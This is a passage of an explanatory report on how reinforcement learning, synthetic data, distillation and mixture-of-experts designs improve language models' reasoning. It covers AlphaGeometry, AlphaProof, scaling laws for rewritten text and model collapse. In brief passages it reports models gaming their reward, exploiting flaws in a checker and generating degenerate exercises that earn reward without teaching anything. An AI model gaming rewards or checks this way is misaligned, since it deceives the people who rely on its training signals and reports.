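One reply is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that they conclude from this measure that reinforcement learning does extend reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand and found at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved. Their check on AIME covered only a handful of questions. Guessing can't explain the programming results, though, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

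Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a study that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model. But when Yang tested the successor, ProRL v2, on physics problems at its 8,000-token training limit, the whole gain came from finishing more answers within that limit.

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can either raise or lower a model's score when it is allowed many attempts. Training their Qwen model on mathematics raised its score on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, the same training raised the score with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024 attempts. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of 16 answers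 from the base model, but 16 answers are too few to show that the base model would never use it. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that making rare strategies more common can produce either result without creating new strategies.

Yang counted the problems that a trained model could solve but its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5 percent held up on further sampling or a reading of the solutions. However, these starting models had already learned from the outputs of stronger reasoning models, so there may have been less for reinforcement learning to add.

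In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in an answer reinforcement learning makes a difference. They had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but wherever its first choice of token differed from that of the version trained with reinforcement learning, they used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 percent of all tokens. The base model alone scored 10.0 percent, the trained model 19.3 percent and the combination 18.4 percent. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2 percent.

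The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed help with a few decisions. Using its own first choice at those points gave only 14.7 percent. A method that makes a model favour the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability brought no consistent gain on these problems. The training had added information about which choices to make.

On balance, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though it also extends them somewhat on problems the base model rarely solves. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning runs were small by the standards of the leading companies. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

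Greater reliability can still be very useful. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success, and a person or program then has to identify the right answer. If training raises the success rate to one in two, a single attempt gives the same chance.

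## Synthetic data for specialised problem solving

People have written a limited number of hard problems with answers that a program can check, so developers of reasoning models also use synthetic data. Its value depends largely on what makes it correct. The table lists the usual sources of correctness, which developers often combine.

| What makes the data correct | What a model can learn from it | How it fails |
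|---|---|---|
| A symbolic program generates each problem together with its solution | Tasks that are hard to do but easy to set, such as factoring a number that the program made by multiplying two primes | The program covers only what its formal language can express, and most of its problems may be easy |
| A model writes many answers and a checker keeps the right ones, as in STaR and reinforcement learning | To solve reliably what it could solve only occasionally | Problems the model never solves add nothing, and the model can exploit flaws in the checker |
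| A stronger model writes the text | The stronger model's methods, including some the student would not have found | The student copies the teacher's mistakes and rarely surpasses it |

### AlphaGeometry: working backwards from random figures

Many olympiad geometry problems need an auxiliary construction, an extra point or line not given in the problem. A program can work out what follows from a given figure, but there is no limit to what it could add. Few human proofs exist in computer-readable form, so a model can't easily learn from them which constructions to add. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that learned to choose constructions by training only on generated problems.

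A program built a random figure, one object at a time. Suppose it drew a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, then marked D, the midpoint of BC. A deduction engine then derived every fact it could about the figure, using geometric rules and algebra on angles, ratios and distances. Here it could deduce that the angles at B and C are equal, because triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides.

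Next, the program traced each fact back to a minimal set of premises that proved it. The proof about the angles uses D, but you can describe the triangle and state that its angles are equal without D. The program therefore took D out of the problem and made "construct the midpoint of BC" a step of the solution. This makes an easy deduction harder, because the solver now has to think of D.

The team sampled nearly a billion sets of premises and ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had about 100 million problems with proofs, 9 million of which included an auxiliary construction. They trained a small language model (151 million parameters) on all the proofs, then fine-tuned it on those 9 million.

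AlphaGeometry first runs the deduction engine on a new problem. If the engine doesn't find a proof, the language model adds a construction, and the engine runs again on the larger figure. The two alternate for up to 16 rounds, and the system keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions at each round.

The test was 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. An average gold medallist would solve about 26 of them.

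| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, which turns geometry into polynomial equations | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first stage of training, on all proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning on constructions | 23 |
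| AlphaGeometry with a fifth of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry keeping 8 sequences instead of 512 | 21 |

The first stage of training probably helps because a construction is useful only if the engine can do something with it, and the proofs show what the engine can do. Using a fifth of the data reduced the number of problems solved by four, as did a 64-fold cut in the number of sequences. With only 30 problems, differences this small are imprecise.

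Some of the older methods were stronger than the table suggests. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 21 of the problems without a language model, and 27 by combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) solved 25 by adding points at random and rerunning a faster deduction engine each time. They solved 28 with simple rules favouring points where several lines or circles meet. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs relies on an unproven assumption that three points lie on a line, which lowers AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

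On a new set of 409 problems, adding random points solved 204 and AlphaGeometry solved 177, though Duan and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry with a much smaller search than its developers had used. Their own engine was also about 24 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's. Training did help with the original engine, where the trained model solved 11 additional problems and human-written rules solved 4. But much of what the model learned was how to reduce the search needed, and a faster engine can provide much the same benefit.

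AlphaGeometry2 improved on both the data and the search of the original AlphaGeometry. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the team used about 300 million theorems generated from figures up to twice as large as before. Half of the proofs included auxiliary constructions, up from 9 percent. The team also used larger language models, an engine over 300 times as fast, and several searches that share the facts they prove. The system solved 42 of 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original, and all 30 problems in the older test.

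It is hard to say how much the data contributed because so much changed at once, but the models clearly still depended on search. Without the tree search, they solved 2 of 26 problems that needed auxiliary constructions when they gave only their most likely suggestion, and 9 when they gave 32 suggestions.

The method is also hard to apply to other subjects. It needs a formal language for the subject, a way to sample random premises, an engine that deduces consequences, and a way to trace those consequences back to their premises. Even within geometry, AlphaGeometry2's language can express only 88 percent of the IMO geometry problems from those years, excluding inequalities, for example.

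### AlphaProof: statements, attempts and a proof checker

Computers can check proofs in far more areas of mathematics than those in which they can deduce everything that follows from random premises. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used Lean to train AlphaProof, another DeepMind system.

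AlphaProof needed statements to prove, and people had written few suitable ones in Lean. The team fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, and used it to turn about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong. On 50 IMO problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 percent of the time. A wrong translation can still be useful, because AlphaProof can try to disprove it. If the translator turns "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into "every prime is odd", AlphaProof can use 2 as a counterexample, and Lean can check the disproof.

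The training loop works like this:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement and asks AlphaProof either to prove or to disprove it. It favours statements that AlphaProof has solved on some recent attempts but not on others, and allows more search after failures.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next steps of the proof and estimates how many remain. A search program uses these suggestions to explore many possible proofs.
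3. Lean carries out each step and rejects invalid ones.
4. The network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs. Failed attempts are left out.

The loop then repeats with the improved network. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and translating the problems took roughly another 100,000.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs the same training loop on them before returning to the original. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved with different amounts of computation on two tests, one of past IMO problems outside geometry and one of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

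| Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants for 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation per problem as the first.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the team had Gemini suggest hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

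AlphaProof did much worse in combinatorics. With training on variants, it solved 75.7 percent of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6 percent in algebra, but only 20.3 percent in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where a third of its translations were correct. Poorer training statements may explain part of the difference, though the problems may also be harder for this kind of search.

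### A model that writes its own exercises

AlphaProof's statements mostly came from problems that people had written. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, had a model write its own exercises. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained to write Lean proofs, to solve as many of 3,323 target problems as possible. Copies of the model played three roles. For each unsolved target, the Conjecturer wrote a related but easier problem. The Solver attempted every problem eight times, and Lean checked each attempt. The Guide scored each new problem for relevance to the target, clarity and simplicity.

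The reward for the Conjecturer was:

reward = (1 − s) × g

Here s is the share of the Solver's attempts that succeeded, and g is the Guide's score, from 0 to 1. If the Solver succeeded in two of eight attempts and the Guide's score was 0.8, the reward was 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The reward was zero for problems that the Solver never solved and for the easiest 30 percent.

After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, because it had trained on the targets themselves and the larger version made only about 13,000 attempts in total. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as Khatri and colleagues to both small-model runs, and estimated that self-written exercises raised the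 eventual share of solved targets by 7 percent.

Lean could check the Solver's proofs but not whether an exercise was worth doing. Without the Guide, more than 80 percent of the exercises ended up with several conclusions joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These exercises were difficult enough to earn a reward but taught the Solver little. Even so, removing the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, a small drop given that the estimate varied by about 1 point. When the Conjecturer also didn't see the targets, the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared.

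### Learning from a stronger model

A small model can avoid much of this trial and error by training on the outputs of a stronger model that has already done it. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small public models on the roughly 800,000 samples it had collected for R1, with no reinforcement learning. It also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this model scored 47.0 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 55.0 percent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while a model of the same size trained on R1's samples scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent.

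This is probably because the small model rarely produced reasoning as good as R1's, so reinforcement learning had little of it to reward. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's outputs can add new ways of reasoning. But the comparison leaves out the resources used to train R1. Most of the samples had also passed a correctness filter, so the small models were learning from checked answers as well as from a teacher.

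DeepSeek used distillation differently in its 2026 model V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, each by fine-tuning followed by GRPO, the algorithm it had used for R1. It then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single model. The student writes its own answers, and the training program compares its probabilities for each next token with a teacher's. Training minimises this sum:

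loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of teacher i, and is zero when they match. The weight given to that teacher is wᵢ. If the student gives "plus" and "minus" a probability of 50 percent each, and the mathematics teacher gives them 90 and 10 percent, KL is 0.51. Training lowers it by making the student give "plus" a higher probability.

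This gives the student much more feedback than a single reward for a whole answer would. The student also gets corrections on its own mistakes, whereas the small R1 models were fine-tuned only on text that R1 had written. DeepSeek replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed subjects with this method, and says it largely avoids the performance loss that mixing subjects often causes.

DeepSeek uses the word "experts" both for these specialists and for the sub-networks inside a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. A specialist is a complete language model that DeepSeek trains for a particular field and needs only until the student has learned from it. The sub-networks in an MoE model all train together as parts of one model, and nobody assigns them a subject. The larger version of V4 is itself an MoE model, and each of its 61 layers uses six of 384 sub-networks for a given token, plus one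 that every token passes through.

### Whether a model can learn more than its generator knows

People sometimes object that a model can't learn anything from generated data that the generator hadn't already learned, and for plain imitation this is roughly right. A student that perfectly fits a teacher's unfiltered answers ends up with the teacher's probabilities, including its errors. The precise version of the objection in information theory is that processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data.

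A checker changes this because its verdicts come from outside the generator. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts. Learning that an attempt is correct provides log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information, and finding a correct attempt takes 100 tries on average. At a success rate of one in a million, a correct attempt provides about 20 bits but takes a million tries on average to find. If the model never succeeds, the checker can only reject its answers.

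Search adds computation, which matters because it is possible to know the rules of a subject without knowing what follows from them. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine had no rules for choosing which constructions to try. The model learned to suggest them from data made by running the engine on an enormous number of figures and working backwards from the results. With the model's suggestions, the system solved 11 problems that the engine couldn't solve alone. The objection therefore fails if "what the generator knows" means what it can do on a given problem in reasonable time. It holds in a weaker sense, since every proof already followed from the engine's rules and the available constructions.

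Training a model on the results of search can also reduce how much search it needs later. AlphaProof's final network solved about 30 percent of the past IMO problems with 300 search steps. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

How far such a loop can go depends on whether there are intermediate problems between those a model can solve and those it can't. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network. It proves that if the network is well connected, a system that finds new theorems by a kind of random walk can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about how the trained prover behaves, and whether the mathematics people care about is connected in this way is an open question.

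The Lean systems all drew on human work or judgement, too. AlphaProof first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and on steps from human proofs. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and identifying their flaws.

### Why gains are weaker without a reliable checker

An unreliable checker does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 95 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right 1 percent of the time, only about 17 percent are, so most of the new training data is wrong on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

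Repeated training makes this worse, as with the helpfulness grader that DeepSeek tried for R1. DeepSeek trained that grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, using another of its models to judge which answer in each pair was better. To limit the damage, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage.

For V4, DeepSeek dropped this kind of grader. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model itself now judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and requires little human labelling. The method should help where judging an answer is easier than writing one. But a model that misses an error when writing an answer may also miss it when grading.

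Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful about imperfect checkers. They point out that people learn from problems they set themselves, checking the results only with their own fallible judgment. However, all their experiments used Lean to check the proofs. For programming, they suggest having the model write unit tests along with each problem, but the model could get those tests wrong.

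## Synthetic data in general pre-training

Most of the text that a general language model learns from has no answer a program could check, so the methods used to generate mathematical proofs don't carry over. Developers still generate text for general pre-training, mostly by having a model rewrite web pages or write textbooks. This could help in two ways. A model might learn more from a generated token than from a token of web text, which would shift the scaling curve by lowering the loss for the same N and D. Or it might learn about as much from each, in which case generated text would let developers continue along the existing curve when good web text runs short. The difference matters to forecasters because some researchers credit better data with most of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

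### phi-1 and its resemblance to the test

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea with phi-1, a programming model from Microsoft with 1.3 billion parameters. The team pre-trained it on about 6 billion tokens of existing code and programming discussion, which a classifier had picked for educational value, and less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks that GPT-3.5 wrote. They then fine-tuned it on about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also from GPT-3.5.

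On HumanEval, a test of 164 short Python functions, phi-1 solved 50.6 percent. StarCoder, which has 12 times as many parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, solved 33.6 percent, or about 41 percent with a better prompt. By the 6ND rule, phi-1's training took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of StarCoder's.

The generated textbooks accounted for only a small part of this. A 350-million-parameter model scored 12.2 percent after training on unfiltered code, 17.7 on filtered code and 20.1 with the textbooks added. The exercises produced the big jump, raising the larger model's score from 29 to 50.6 percent.

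Those exercises look a lot like HumanEval, since both ask for a short Python function that fits a description. To see how much this mattered, the team split the test problems into those with a close match among the exercises and those without. They also retrained phi-1 without the matching exercises. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 without the matching exercises | StarCoder with the better prompt |
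|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7 | 74.6 | 57.7 |
| 93 without one | 26.9 | 32.3 | 29.0 |

The matched problems were easier for StarCoder too, so the resemblance explains only part of the gap between the rows. But almost all of phi-1's lead came from problems like its exercises. People who had not seen the exercises wrote 50 new problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51. Matching StarCoder with so little compute is still impressive, but the result covers only short Python functions, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for GPT-3.5.

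The next model, phi-1.5, was a broader test. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that a version trained only on filtered web text beat other models of its size, and that adding generated text brought it level with models about five times larger. Filtering and generation both helped, so the gain over models trained on ordinary web text can't be attributed to generation alone.

### Three studies that fitted scaling laws

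Later studies trained many models on generated text and fitted curves to the results. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers mathematics. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cover general web text.

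| Study | Generated text | Models | What the law predicts | Compute for generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Mathematics questions and answers, based on web pages | Existing models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained further on up to 4.5 billion tokens | Error rate on MATH | Not counted |
| Kang and colleagues | Rewritten web pages, and textbooks | New models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens | Loss on varied English text | Not counted |
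| Roberts and colleagues | Web pages rewritten as tutorials, tables, question lists or mathematical explanations | New models of up to 22 billion parameters | Bits per byte on 16 kinds of text | Counted, except for training the rewriter |

Qin and colleagues built a system called SynthLLM that extracts concepts from mathematical web pages, combines them into new questions and has a model answer them. They fitted this law:

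error = B/(D′ + D^β) + E

D is the number of generated tokens, and D′ represents what the model had already learned in pre-training. The curves correctly predicted the results at 4.5 billion tokens, where the 3-billion-parameter model solved 60.0 percent of MATH problems and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3 percent.

The study's best-known claim, that gains level off near 300 billion tokens, is an extrapolation to 67 times the largest dataset the team used. The same curves predict that the smaller model will overtake the larger one, by 84.4 to 83.2 percent at 4 trillion tokens. This seems unlikely, so the ceilings probably can't be determined from the data. The models had also finished their ordinary pre-training, so the result is little evidence of whether synthetic data can replace web text.

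Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on web text, and that models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse. Mixtures did much better than generated text alone. A model trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30 percent.

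It isn't clear why mixtures do best. Generated text has a slightly narrower vocabulary, and a model does badly on words it has rarely seen, which is a reason to keep some web text. But that doesn't explain why the mixtures did better than web text alone, which had the word frequencies closest to the test's. The baseline was unfiltered web text, so part of the speed-up may also come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could do with much less compute.

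### A scaling law with a price for rewriting

The law of Roberts and colleagues makes the constant E in the Chinchilla formula depend on the data and adds one new term, F:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the amount of natural text available. F is a penalty for repeating natural text, and it is zero as long as there is enough of it. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data:

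E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The first logarithm gives how much removing natural text raises E(R), and the second gives how much adding rewrites lowers it. λₙ and λₛ measure how much of the test text is covered better by natural text and by rewrites, respectively, and ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well the other source covers those same parts. With the published constants, E(R) is 0.806 bits per byte without rewrites, 0.730 with 10 percent rewrites, 0.723 at the best share of 33 percent, and 0.790 with rewrites alone. Raising the share of rewrites from zero to 10 percent therefore gives most of the benefit.

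Rewriting also takes compute. A rewriter with Nᵣ parameters uses about 2Nᵣ FLOP to read each token of the source and another 2Nᵣ to write each new one, so the total is:

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

This overhead is large for a small model but hardly matters for a big one. When the compute used for generation is counted, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 percent at 10²² FLOP.

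The team tested the forecast by training four models with 22 billion parameters, using about 10²² FLOP each. The rewriter was SmolLM2, a public model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training text | Average bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Natural text only | 1.061 |
| 32 percent rewrites | 0.983 |
| 50 percent rewrites | 0.988 |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 |
| SmolLM2 itself, for comparison | 0.972 |

The predicted share performed best of the four, and its loss was within 1.1 percent of the forecast, even though the law came from runs no more than 1/33 the size. The result also contradicts another 2026 projection, cited by Roberts and colleagues, that paraphrased text should stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

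The law makes the unusual assumption that rewrites lower the final loss by a fixed amount and don't affect how fast a model approaches it, and the measured gains at nine compute budgets fit this well. As the rest of the loss shrinks with scale, a fixed reduction is worth more compute. The fitted constants imply a compute-equivalent gain of about 4 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 32 at 10²², not counting the compute used to generate the rewrites. They also imply that no run on natural text alone, however large, could match a run on the mixture that used more than 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. I would not take that threshold literally, because a second fit puts it at 1.75 × 10²⁴, and no run in the study used more than about 10²² FLOP, so I would not take the second number literally either.

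The gain also depends heavily on what the natural text lacks. A third of the average improvement came from computer code, one of the 16 test sources, where the figure fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The natural text contained little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on plenty, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned from that code. On ordinary web pages and Wikipedia the change was 0.01 or less, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 61.9 to 62.2 percent. When the team switched to DCLM, a stronger collection of web text, the best share fell to about 8 percent and the reduction in final loss shrank from 0.083 to 0.006.

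### When natural text runs out

A second set of experiments is closer to the situation of a leading developer, who has limited good text and no better model to use. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of natural text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on that text, then used 4,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to rewrite. The examples totaled only 7 million tokens, so they could add little outside knowledge.

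A 3-billion-parameter model trained for 24 passes over the same natural text ended at a loss of 1.512 bits per byte because it had begun to memorise the text. Its best checkpoint, from earlier in the run, reached 1.241. With the same compute, a model trained on a mix containing 47 percent rewritten text reached 1.178. The best share of rewritten text grew with the compute budget, from 13 percent at 3 passes to 71 percent at 24.

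Here the rewrites mostly extend the supply of training text. They add almost no new facts, but they present the same facts in different words, so the model can learn from them instead of memorising one version. In the fit for the 1-billion-parameter model, avoiding repetition explains the whole benefit. The gains were also uneven. On general knowledge questions, the 3-billion-parameter model did better without rewrites until the budget exceeded 6 passes.

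### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also do serious damage by removing rare topics. If one document in a collection of 100 is about orchids, a perfect model of the collection gives orchids a probability of 1 percent. If that model writes the next 100 documents, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none is about orchids. If none is, the next model can't bring orchids back. Orchids may also become more common by chance for a while, but within ten rounds they disappear more than 80 percent of the time. After enough rounds, all 100 documents are about the same topic.

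Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models first lose rare content, and later their output has little variety. Real models also add errors of their own, which the next generation learns. The team fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next generation on the replacement, and so on. Performance got worse over the generations, but only slightly when each generation also saw a random 10 percent of the original text.

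Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that generated data replace the old data. They compared this with a collection that keeps everything and grows by one generated batch per generation. For a simple linear model they could work out the error exactly, as a multiple of the first generation's error:

replacing: n

accumulating: 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

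After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if each generation's data replace the previous data, and 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. Similarly, the loss of small language models trained on children's stories rose with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. (The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.) Enlarging the dataset was not enough to prevent the decline, as models still got worse when a growing amount of purely generated text replaced the earlier data.

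Accumulation is much closer to practice, since developers keep their old collections, add new human text and filter what they collect. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists fresh real data in each round as another known remedy. Rewriting is safer still in one respect, because every generated document starts from a real one. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten pages in a single round of training, but did see the predicted pattern with textbooks a model wrote from keywords.

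A model can avoid collapse and still get worse, as the error of 1.64 times the original shows. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation preserved the main differences between faces but lost details such as glasses.

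### Counting the teacher's compute

The apparent gain from generated text depends on whether the teacher's compute is counted. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, 300 billion of which a teacher rewrote. The student's training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and it performs as well as a model trained without generated text using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rewriting the text takes 4 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

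| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8 × 10²² | 10 |
| Plus generation | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.6 |
| Plus a hundredth of the teacher's training | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 |

The second row applies to a developer who can download the teacher, and the third to a company that trains a teacher and uses it for a hundred such projects. The last row applies if the teacher is trained only to produce this one student, in which case the project wastes compute.

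A smaller teacher, with 8 billion parameters, would change the second row a lot. The same rewriting would take under 10²² FLOP, and the gain would be 8.3 if the text were equally good. It may well be, since Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator produced training text that was no better than an 8-billion-parameter generator's and sometimes worse, although the 8-billion one did better than one with 3 billion.

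The same accounting shrinks the gain in the 22-billion-parameter experiment. Generation added less than 2 percent to the compute, but training SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times as much as training the student. Counting all of that training compute toward the one student would cut the implied gain from 32 to about 2.6.

### Why followers benefit more than the leader

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared distillation with ordinary training, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In distillation, the student model learned from a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. This was more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and if the student's training budget stayed below a limit that grows with the student's size. If a developer had to train a teacher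 for a single student, ordinary training was better. With enough data or compute, distillation never reached a lower loss than ordinary training.

A follower meets the first condition easily, because another company has already trained the teacher. The leader has no stronger teacher unless it trains one itself, and distillation then mainly gives it models that are cheaper to run. A small model catching up with a tenth of the compute therefore does not imply that the leader's next model will improve tenfold.

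A student model can surpass its teacher. The 22-billion-parameter model with 32 percent rewrites beat SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, and some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained had a lower loss than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. A leading developer can therefore use an older or smaller model to rewrite text for a better one. The best evidence for this is the experiment with 5 billion tokens of natural text, where the rewriter was never stronger than the model it helped, but the largest model in that experiment had only 3 billion parameters.

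## Mixture-of-experts models and the compute they save

Better training text lets a model learn more from each token. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models instead save compute by using only some of their parameters for each token. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's recent models use this design.

### How a layer routes a token

In each layer of a transformer, a feed-forward network processes the information that attention has collected. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters and use most of the compute. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, give the usual formulas:

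sᵢ = x · wᵢ

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), with the sum taken over the k chosen experts

y = Σ gᵢ × FFNᵢ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at this point in the model, and wᵢ is the list the router has learned for expert i. The expert's score, sᵢ, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The router keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights, gᵢ, that add up to 1. The layer's output, y, is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

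Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and a token is represented by the vector x = (1, 2). A real model would use thousands of numbers per token instead of two.

| Expert | Router's numbers, wᵢ | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | Not computed |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.27 | (1, 2) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1.0 | 0 | Not computed |

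Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores, so the layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (1, 2), or (3.19, 0.54). The layer doesn't run experts 2 and 4 for this token. The next token may go to a different pair, and every MoE layer has its own router.

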